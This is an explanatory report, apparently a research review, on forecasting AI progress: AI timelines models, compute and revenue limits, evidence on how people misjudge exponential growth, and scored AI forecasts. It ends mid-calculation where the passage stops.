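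Researchers have rough measurements of the links between capability, revenue and compute. The leading developer's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that would multiply revenue by 8.6 each year. Revenue and the investment it attracts pay for chips. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is $50 billion, three times its 2025 spending, according to testimony by its president that Epoch AI cites. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* measures how compute affects capability by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share training methods. Ten times the training compute gave about 2.8 times the task horizon.

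The link from capability to revenue is the weakest of these, because revenue also depends on how much compute a developer sets aside for customers and on its profit margin.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The most detailed public model of the loop is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It tracks effective compute, which doubles if a new training method gets the same ability from half the computation, even without a single new chip. The model repeats these steps:

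1. The forecaster supplies growth paths for the leading developer's compute and human staff.
2. Effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do, along an S-curve. It also determines the AI's research taste, meaning how well it chooses experiments and learns from them.
3. The model combines human and AI labor with the compute available for experiments to get a total research effort.
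4. That effort makes the software more efficient, but each further gain takes more work because ideas get harder to find.
5. Better software and more chips raise effective compute, and the calculation starts again from the second step.

The main output is a set of dates for AI capability milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI that the leading company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher meets the same test for the company's whole research staff. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

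Nobody knows how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The original version of the model set this threshold from METR's task horizons alone. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternative ways to set it, using either how much AI speeds up programmers or company revenue.

### Setting the threshold

The modelers estimate how task horizons grow with effective compute and guess how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. The guess is hard to defend. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modelers, wondered in December 2025 whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough or whether a 100-year horizon would be needed. The forecast also depends on whether horizons grow exponentially or faster. Switching Kokotajlo's version of the model to exponential growth delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by five years,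 to 2034.

The modelers prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. If uplift is u today, doubles (in this sense) every d months and must reach U, the wait is

d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were an uplift of 2× today, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20×. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

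| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Doublings needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4× | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.3× | 6.0 | February 2029 |
| Uplift is only 1.04× | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | 4.2 | March 2030 |
| Requirement is 32× | 5.0 | September 2028 |

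Of the three inputs, the requirement matters least, which is the method's main advantage over task horizons. The other two are poorly known. A METR study of programmers found an uplift of 1.04× to 1.2×, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff gave an estimate of 4×.

The evidence for the doubling time is weaker still. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months, so the portion above 1× doubled 3.6 times, or about once every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to 3.5 months because the second survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's trend. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because the earlier one is a median for heavy users of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose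 five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. If the 12× that Anthropic staff reported in October were accurate, uplift would be less than one doubling from the requirement.

The revenue method converts effective compute into ECI points and ECI points into revenue. Its last step, estimating how much the leading developer would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder, is again a guess. At 15 ECI points a year, the rate the model currently assumes, a tenfold increase in the required revenue delays the predicted date by a year.

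Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three methods and took the agreement as some reason for confidence. The agreement is weak evidence, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and all three use the same forecast of growth in effective compute. The modelers acknowledge that they may have favored numbers that confirmed their views, and Eli Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting its inputs.

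### The 2026 updates

The forecasts for an Automated Coder moved earlier twice in eight months:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April forecasts changed mainly because of task horizons. METR had released its revised task suite, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimated current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this cut alone brings his forecast date for the Automated Coder forward by about six months, roughly a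 third of his total change.

In August the new methods mattered more than new data. The modelers also agreed to forecast the date assuming that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Some had already been assuming this, and others hadn't thought much about it. Each then adjusted the model's output by hand. Lifland allowed for errors in the model and shortages of training data, and ended with an 80% interval from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, whose median was January 2029, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

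Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in response to METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They calculate that AI itself was speeding up overall progress by 1.7×. Their August model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets. Kokotajlo had previously put even odds on a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In the update, all the forecasters expected one in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and gave a 35–65% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

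One of their methods kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7× speed-up, which put the Superhuman AI Researcher in February 2027. This is a standard way to update a model, but here it discards more than 96% of the simulations and relies on the most extreme ones. If the model missed the speed-up because its structure is wrong, the remaining simulations are no more reliable than the discarded ones. The modelers investigated why the model missed the speed-up but reached no strong conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations, which do not depend on those few simulations, mostly gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

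Other forecasters moved in the same direction but not as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's evidence covers only AI research and does not show that an AI that excels at it would soon match experts in fields where data are harder to collect.

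Tadepalli also doubts the large speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI models. The 98% figure implies that a team's speed grows roughly with the square root of its size, so a sevenfold speed-up is equivalent to having about 50 times the staff. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to use current models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, that is a speed-up of about 1.3×. This estimate excludes any speed-up from GPT-5.2 itself, so the full effect of AI is larger, but it would have to be much larger to reach 7×.

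### Limits on training time, power, chips and money

The AI Futures Model takes the growth of compute as an input, so its dates are only as good as that input. Developers have raised training compute partly by running their chips for longer, and Epoch AI estimates that this stops paying after about nine months. A developer that starts a run is mostly committed to the chips and algorithms of that day. If these improve by a combined factor p each year, a run that starts L years before a fixed deadline achieves an amount of useful training proportional to

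L × p^(−L)

The best length for a training run is L = 1/ln p years, where p is the factor by which algorithms and hardware together improve each year. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3× a year and that the computing a dollar buys grows 1.35× a year, so p is 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A developer planning a longer run would do better to wait and start with better algorithms and hardware.

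Training time for the largest language models has grown by 1.4× a year since 2020. If that trend continues, it will reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in training compute would then fall from 5× a year to about 3.6× if nothing else changed. Faster research would bring the limit closer. If algorithms improved 6× a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best run would last less than six months.

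Developers can make up the difference with more chips, but larger orders take longer to fill. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives rough figures:

| What a developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
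| A very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

These delays slow the revenue loop. A developer that earns more than expected in late 2026 can rent existing chips immediately, but a new chip factory ordered with that revenue would not open until about 2031. Investors who want the factory sooner have to pay for it before the revenue exists.

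Power capacity is growing somewhat more slowly than it was. OpenAI's capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and the company forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, capacity would grow 2.5× a year from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Compute can grow faster than power capacity because each generation of chips does more computation with the same electricity.

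Leading developers have also grown by taking a larger share of the chips that exist. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data center that the rival developer xAI had built for itself, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips. The deal gave Anthropic more compute and added none to the world's supply. If a group of developers starts with a share s of the world's AI compute, its share after t years is

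s × (developers' growth factor / world growth factor)^t

AI companies' share of the world's AI compute can never exceed 100%. Epoch AI illustrates this limit with an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20%, and their compute grows 4× a year while the world's grows 3×. At these rates, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. Soon afterward they would have every AI chip in the world, and their compute could then grow no faster than the total.

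The limit could come sooner. The computing power of chips sold each quarter is now growing about 2.5× a year, and if that continues, growth in the total stock will gradually approach that rate. At 2.5×, the two companies would reach the limit 3.4 years after the end of 2025, in mid-2029, rather than after 5.6 years, in 2031. Google, Meta and xAI also want chips, so supply should start to constrain the two companies well before either date.

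To keep compute growing 4× a year after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year. Spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Even if it only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about 8% of today's world economy. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Without that speedup, it still does not expect progress to stop, because flat spending would add chips every year and researchers would keep finding better methods.

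### Task horizons under a compute slowdown

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates what slower compute growth would do to METR's trend. It assumes that the horizon is a fixed power, ε, of effective compute, and that over time software efficiency grows at a constant multiple, r, of the growth rate of compute for experiments. If training and experiments get constant shares of a developer's compute, then

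horizon growth = ε × (1 + r) × compute growth

where growth means the yearly change in the logarithm. Halving compute growth in this sense, from 4× a year to 2×, therefore halves horizon growth and doubles the doubling time.

Comparing Llama and Qwen models gives an ε of about 0.45. A single slope fits both families well, which supports the assumption of a fixed power, although the largest models gained somewhat less than it predicts. The paper then applies the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% success arrives seven years later than it otherwise would. The slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them falls in the years of slower compute growth. If returns to compute are diminishing, as the results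 for the largest models suggest they might be, the delay for a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

Part of this forecast is already out of date. By November 2026, before the slowdown had begun, the best models had 50% horizons of about a week on METR's new tasks. Horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, but measured compute growth had not sped up to match, so strict proportionality between the two growth rates has already failed once. The formula may still describe how slower compute growth would affect horizons from here. It implies that if developers' compute growth fell from 4× a year to the 2.5× of chip sales, a 3.6-month doubling time would lengthen to about 5.4 months.

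The formula leaves out AI labor. Its main version treats compute for experiments as the only input to better software, so adding automated researchers would not change the forecast. A variant that includes human researchers gives almost the same result, with horizon growth falling 45% rather than 50% when compute growth halves. Neither version accounts for the number or quality of researchers rising as the models improve.

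METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, makes AI labor central. It has 8 parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't use task horizons at all. If f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, people concentrate on the rest, which multiplies their effective number by 1/(1 − f). Automating half the tasks doubles it, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The software then improves at a rate

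growth of S ∝ (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

where S is software efficiency, L is human labor and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. As S and C rise, f climbs an S-curve toward 1 but never reaches it.

Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6× a year until 2029, and that growth then slows gradually to 1.25× a year. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation around 2032, because AI labor keeps improving the software.

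The two models disagree mostly about whether extra labor helps much without extra compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's experience rules out the strongest claims of a compute bottleneck, since more AI labor has already roughly doubled the speed of progress. Compute could still become the bottleneck later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. The argument against the strongest claims also depends on labor having caused the speed-up. Tadepalli attributes about as much of the speed-up to compute for experiments as to labor, and estimates that twice the usual amount of this compute would by itself raise the pace of progress by 24%.

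### Measured and judged inputs

Kwa calls the inputs to the simpler model "basically educated guesses". One input sets how much effective compute must rise for a given increase in automation. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute at the optimistic end of Kwa's range and 240 million times as much at the pessimistic end. If effective compute kept growing at the model's initial rate of 13× a year, these increases would take 2.7 and 7.5 years. In Kwa's sensitivity test, this input and β delay the result most, while the others have modest effects. The model reaches 99% automation after 2036 only if both this input and β have pessimistic values.

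In all these models, the inputs with the best data describe the past, and the ones that decide the date describe AI that does not exist yet:

| Part of the forecast | Measured or estimated from data | Judged |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Growth up to 2025 | Growth after about 2028 |
| Task horizon | Recent doubling time | Horizon an Automated Coder needs; whether doublings speed up |
| Coding uplift | Staff surveys and a few studies | Current level and doubling time; uplift needed |
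| Revenue | Growth per ECI point | Revenue when coding is automated |
| Research | Slowly improving data on research taste | How fast ideas get harder to find |

The AI Futures Project's revision of its own forecast shows the effect of the right-hand column. When the project replaced its 2025 model in December of that year, the date for a superhuman coder (a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder) moved from January 2027 to December 2031 with median inputs. The project attributes about one year of this five-year delay to revised inputs, mostly concerning task horizons, and two years to giving early automation less effect, partly by fixing a bug. It attributes another year to slower projected growth in compute and staff, and the last to including compute for experiments, which the old model had left out. Most of the change therefore came from rethinking how AI research works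 rather than from new data.

The 2026 updates then reversed most of that delay, and they relied more on data than the earlier revision did. The models still help show which quantities forecasters should try to measure, most clearly coding uplift. Repeating a careful study every six months on the same kind of programmers would replace two of Kokotajlo's three guesses with measurements. Backtesting the models is much harder, and Kwa considers it probably infeasible because AI automated very little research before 2025.

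## Experiments and historical cases on judging growth

Several inputs to these models are people's guesses about how fast something will grow and for how long. Psychologists and economists have studied such guesses since the 1970s, mostly on subjects other than AI. People who know the growth rate usually guess far too low when they estimate the resulting amount, while guesses about how long fast growth will last can be either too long or too short.

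### Continuing a series of numbers

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series by intuition. A typical series in these early experiments was 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, with each number about 2.7 times the one before. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants in the 1975 study gave estimates below half the correct value, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

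Wagenaar and Sagaria found that people do multiply at each step, but by too small a number. If the true series grows by a factor of e^b per step, people's answers grow by a factor of

α × e^(βb)

where β is the share of the growth rate they take into account and α is a general willingness to name large numbers. Typically β was below 0.2 and α was 1 or slightly more. In the series above, b is 1, so someone with a β of 0.2 and an α of 1 multiplies by 1.22 instead of 2.72. Four steps after 148, that person expects about 330, while the series has reached about 8,100.

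Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, found that people underestimated growth more when they were given more data. The study gave 128 psychology students three, five or seven numbers covering the same range. The paper's fitted results imply typical answers of about 780, 440 and 320 respectively, where the correct answer is 8,100. Wagenaar and Timmers suggest that people judge growth from the first few differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when the numbers are closer together. If so, monthly figures would give a weaker impression of growth than yearly ones.

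*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977) found that people judged exponential growth much better when the series was reversed so that the numbers fell, although even then only about a quarter gave statistically correct answers to the numerical problems.

### How common the bias is

The students in the 1978 experiment had 20 seconds per problem, so their answers may be a poor guide to how people make decisions that matter to them. Levy and Tasoff ran a stricter test of the bias in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*. They asked a representative sample of Americans questions about investments online, paid them for accuracy, and let them use a calculator or ask a friend.

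Levy and Tasoff gave each person an accuracy score, here called a. In their model, someone who invests $1 for T years at an interest rate i expects it to grow to

(1 + a × i)^T + (1 − a) × i × T

When the score is 1, the second term is zero and the answer is correct. A person who scores 0 ignores compounding and adds the same amount of interest every year. About a third of participants scored 0, the median was 0.6, and 96% scored below 1. The next table applies the formula to $100 at 10% a year.

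| Years | Correct value | Median person (a = 0.6) | No compounding (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $110 | $110 | $110 |
| 10 | $259 | $219 | $200 |
| 20 | $673 | $401 | $300 |
| 30 | $1,745 | $694 | $400 |

In the model, people judge the first year correctly, and three-quarters of the participants did get one-period questions exactly right. The error comes from compounding, so it grows with both the rate and the number of periods. Neither age nor education predicted a participant's score.

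Neglecting compounding can also make people expect too much. When returns fluctuate, people with this bias tend to use the ordinary average of the rates. A 10% gain followed by a 10% loss is a 1% loss overall, but it looks to them like breaking even. The error is much larger at the growth rates of young companies. If revenue grows 400% in one year and not at all in the next, it ends up at 5 times its starting level. Someone who averages the two rates to 200% a year and compounds that average expects it to reach 9 times that level.

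*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) found that households that underestimated the interest rate on a loan more tended to borrow more and save less, even after controlling for many other household characteristics. It used US surveys from 1977 and 1983 that asked people what they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly installments, and what interest rate that implied. If someone answered $1,200, dividing the $200 of interest by $1,000 gives 20%, but the true annual rate is about 35% because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only at the start.

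Levy and Tasoff criticize that measure because it relies on one unpaid question that requires several steps of arithmetic and some idea of typical interest rates. But their own measure gives a similar result. People who compounded correctly had 55–90% more savings than fully biased people of similar income, age and education. Both findings are correlations, so habits that make people good at both arithmetic and saving could explain part of the difference.

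### COVID-19 and the remedies that helped

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test the bias on growth that people were living through. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to guess the number of US cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, people underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

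Two simple remedies worked. A three-sentence warning that cases were doubling every three days made people's estimates of past growth less linear. In another experiment, participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the total 15 days later. Those who first estimated four intermediate totals, three days apart, gave final answers 173% higher than those who predicted the final total directly. Both remedies also increased support for social distancing.

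Higher guesses reflected better arithmetic, but they weren't necessarily more accurate as forecasts. Doubling every three days for 15 days multiplies cases by 32. Growth in recorded US cases slowed to well below that pace in early April, so a participant who calculated correctly would probably have guessed too high.

The wording of the question can matter more than a warning. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, told 459 students at Swiss universities that a country had 974 cases. They used four versions, combining two descriptions of the same growth with two ways of asking about it.

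| Growth described as | Question | Median answer | Correct answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | 15,000 | About 1 million | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | 256,000 | About 1 million | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

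At 26% a day, cases would reach 15,000 in 12 days, so the median student in the first group missed 18 days of growth. Students who had to name a date instead of a number did not make this systematic error. Students who knew that other people underestimate exponential growth still underestimated it themselves.

An ordinary graph had no effect in Levy and Tasoff's experiment, but Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, found less bias when 521 people extrapolated from charts with a logarithmic axis. Calculators help with the arithmetic, but according to *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (2019), they do not correct a misunderstanding of how exponential growth works, and people greatly overestimate how accurate their answers are.

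Expertise reduced the error in real forecasts but did not remove it. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public to predict the effects of COVID-19 by the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts, who included epidemiologists and statisticians, did better than even the most numerate quarter of the public, but still substantially underestimated the pandemic. Poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain the epidemiologists' errors. They also had to predict how governments and the public would behave for eight months.

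### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

The most often cited institutional case is the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Its annual *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly showed much less solar power than the world went on to build. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that the main scenario in the 2018 edition had the world adding 90 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity a year by 2035. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, energy researchers at LUT University in Finland, wrote in pv magazine that the world added 593 GW in 2024, which is more than six times as much.

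Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook* describes how the error recurred. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that annual installations would stay about level, so total capacity would grow in a straight line. If installations actually grow 30% a year, a flat projection is 3.7 times too low after five years, even if it starts from the latest data.

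Even the agency's scenarios for strong climate action were low. In the 2022 edition's path to net-zero emissions by 2050, solar installations peak at 657 GW a year in 2040, only slightly more than were installed in 2024.

The IEA generally replies that "none of the scenarios in the WEO [World Energy Outlook] are a forecast" and that they show what would follow from different policy choices. This is a fair defense of any single scenario. A scenario that holds policies fixed will be too low if governments later increase their support for solar, and the agency cannot be blamed for leaving out policies that nobody had adopted yet. The reply is a weaker defense of a long series of errors in the same direction, since the agency could see the pattern too and readers use the scenarios to plan.

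The reply also does not cover the IEA's separate medium-term report, which does make forecasts. According to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025), the October 2025 report cut its forecast of renewable energy growth for 2025–2030 by 5%, mostly because of solar. It put solar additions in 2025 at nearly 600 GW. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* gives average additions of 540–650 GW a year in the 2025 outlook's two scenarios, so the projection is roughly flat again. It could be right this time, since additions in 2025 were on course to be barely higher than in 2024. Lopez and colleagues had expected them to reach 1,000 GW a year by 2030.

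The IEA's record does not show a general habit of underestimating growth. Pielke, in *Hits and Misses*, finds that its scenarios based on existing policies tracked total energy demand well. Those from 2006 to 2008 projected a huge increase in coal power, but the agency had cut that projection substantially by 2010. Nuclear power has fallen short of every IEA climate scenario since 2010.

### Forecasting solar from its cost trend

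Forecasters could have predicted solar costs better by extending the historical trend. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams of energy modelers outside the IEA.

| | Yearly fall in cost | Total fall over ten years |
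|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 23% |
| Upper limit of all projections | 6% | 46% |
| What happened | 15% | 80% |

Policy assumptions cannot explain much of this gap, because no scenario came close, whatever policies it assumed. Way and colleagues attribute the gap to limits that the modelers built in, such as a minimum cost for solar. Real costs have already fallen below several of these minimums.

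Their own method uses Wright's law, which relates the cost of a technology to the total amount ever produced:

cost ∝ (cumulative production)^(−w)

Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by the same percentage, which is determined by the exponent w. If production grows exponentially, cost falls exponentially too. Researchers had already tested the method on 50 technologies by making forecasts from past dates, using only the cost data available at the time. Across about 6,000 forecasts reaching up to 20 years ahead, the errors were about as large as the method predicted. A 2010 forecast of 2020 solar costs, based on a simpler version of the law, was far more accurate than any of the modelers' or the IEA's forecasts.

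This is good evidence for extending cost trends, but weaker evidence for extending growth in installations. When Way and colleagues tested the method on solar, they used the amount of solar actually built and predicted only the cost, whereas someone forecasting from 2010 would have had to predict both.

The method also depends on choosing a technology that is improving. Way and colleagues note that the costs of most technologies, adjusted for inflation, have stayed roughly constant. Nuclear power spread about as fast in the 1970s as solar and wind have recently, but its costs did not fall, and its growth levelled off. A forecaster in 1975 who looked only at installations would have expected that growth to continue.

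### How long fast company growth lasts

The evidence suggests that people tend to overestimate the growth of individual companies. In 2003, Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok tested whether US companies that had grown quickly continued to do so. If growth were random, half of all companies would beat the median each year, and 1 in 32 would do so five years in a row. Long-term profit growth was no more persistent than chance would produce, while sales growth was somewhat more persistent. Stock analysts' long-term growth forecasts were too optimistic and did little to identify which companies would grow fastest.

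Bordalo, Gennaioli, La Porta and Shleifer later proposed an explanation for analysts' excessive optimism about fast-growing companies. Rapid growth really is a sign of a future giant, but analysts exaggerate how strong a sign it is. Suppose 1% of young companies will become giants, and that 80% of those future giants grow very fast early on, compared with 8% of the rest. Among the fast growers, future giants then make up

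0.01 × 0.80 / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.08) ≈ 9%

Fast growth makes a company nine times as likely to become a giant, but ten out of eleven fast growers still don't become one. An analyst who pictures Google in its early years and puts the chance at 30% is overreacting to a real pattern. The four economists also found that shares in the companies with the most optimistic growth forecasts later earned lower returns than shares in those with the most pessimistic ones.

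Growth usually slows even sooner for large companies. You and Bye call it "extremely rare" for a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue to grow over 100% a year. They quote Exponential View as observing that growth at traditional software companies peaks and then levels off within a year or two of the company finding a product that customers want. Revenue also can't keep doubling indefinitely, because nine doublings would take a company from $1 billion to $512 billion, about as much as the biggest companies in the world.

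OpenAI and Anthropic have both beaten this base rate by a wide margin, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it now. A base rate describes a typical member of a group, and a company that has doubled several times since reaching $1 billion is no longer typical. But people chose to study these two companies because they had grown so fast, and selecting companies that way makes growth look more persistent than an investor could have counted on beforehand.

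### Errors of arithmetic and errors of duration

Forecasting growth requires judging how long a rate will last and calculating the level it will produce. The laboratory experiments mostly test the calculation. Participants are given the rate, or shown a series in which it never changes, and their answers are too low. Stock analysts and energy modelers have computers to do the compounding, so their errors come from misjudging how long growth will last. Analysts expected temporary growth to continue. The IEA's solar scenarios had growth stopping almost at once, but it continued.

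The solar record is therefore not an example of exponential growth bias in the psychologists' sense, although people often cite the two together. It also does not show that extending a trend is generally safe. The computing trend that OpenAI published in 2018 slowed soon afterward, and a forecast that compounded it correctly would have been too high by a factor of thousands.

The two errors can also cancel out. Suppose a company's revenue will triple next year and then grow 1.5× in each of the following two years. The table shows what four people would forecast for the end of the third year, as a multiple of today's revenue.

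| | Compounds correctly | Ignores compounding |
|---|---|---|
| Expects growth to slow as it will | 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 6.75 | 1 + 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4 |
| Expects tripling to continue | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 |

The person who makes both mistakes forecasts 7, which is almost exactly right. If that person learned to compound but didn't question how long the tripling would last, their forecast would be four times too high.

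## Scored forecasts of AI growth

Some forecasters have recorded predictions about AI with dates attached and later checked them against events. They have mostly underestimated revenue. They have both overestimated and underestimated AI's abilities, and some of their largest errors were forecasts of growth that did not happen.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a forecasting tournament the institute ran in 2022. The 169 participants came from two groups: experts in subjects such as AI and climate change, and superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting events. At the time of scoring, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of those were about AI test results, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely.

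| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

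If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But the same improvements in language models contributed to all of them. If the results were as strongly correlated as possible, the chance would be that of the least likely one, about 1 in 43. The superforecasters expected too little progress, but their four errors may all come from underestimating the same improvements.

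The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute thinks the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

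### The AI 2025 survey

AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, ran a survey from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people responded and that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The respondents were far from representative of general opinion. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

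The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
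| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

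The median forecasts for benchmarks were good. Those for software were too high, as many respondents expected scores to climb until almost every problem was solved. Those for Cybench were too low, because some respondents did not extend the existing trend and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking. For FrontierMath, the median of forecasts made before the o3 announcement was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median of those made afterward was about 10% above it.

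Revenue was the largest underestimate, at 1.9 times too low, and the intervals were also too narrow. Part of the error came from the survey itself. The starting value used an August figure for OpenAI, and the combined total at the end of 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion. The error therefore has two parts:

30.4/16 = (6.4/4.7) × (4.75/3.4)

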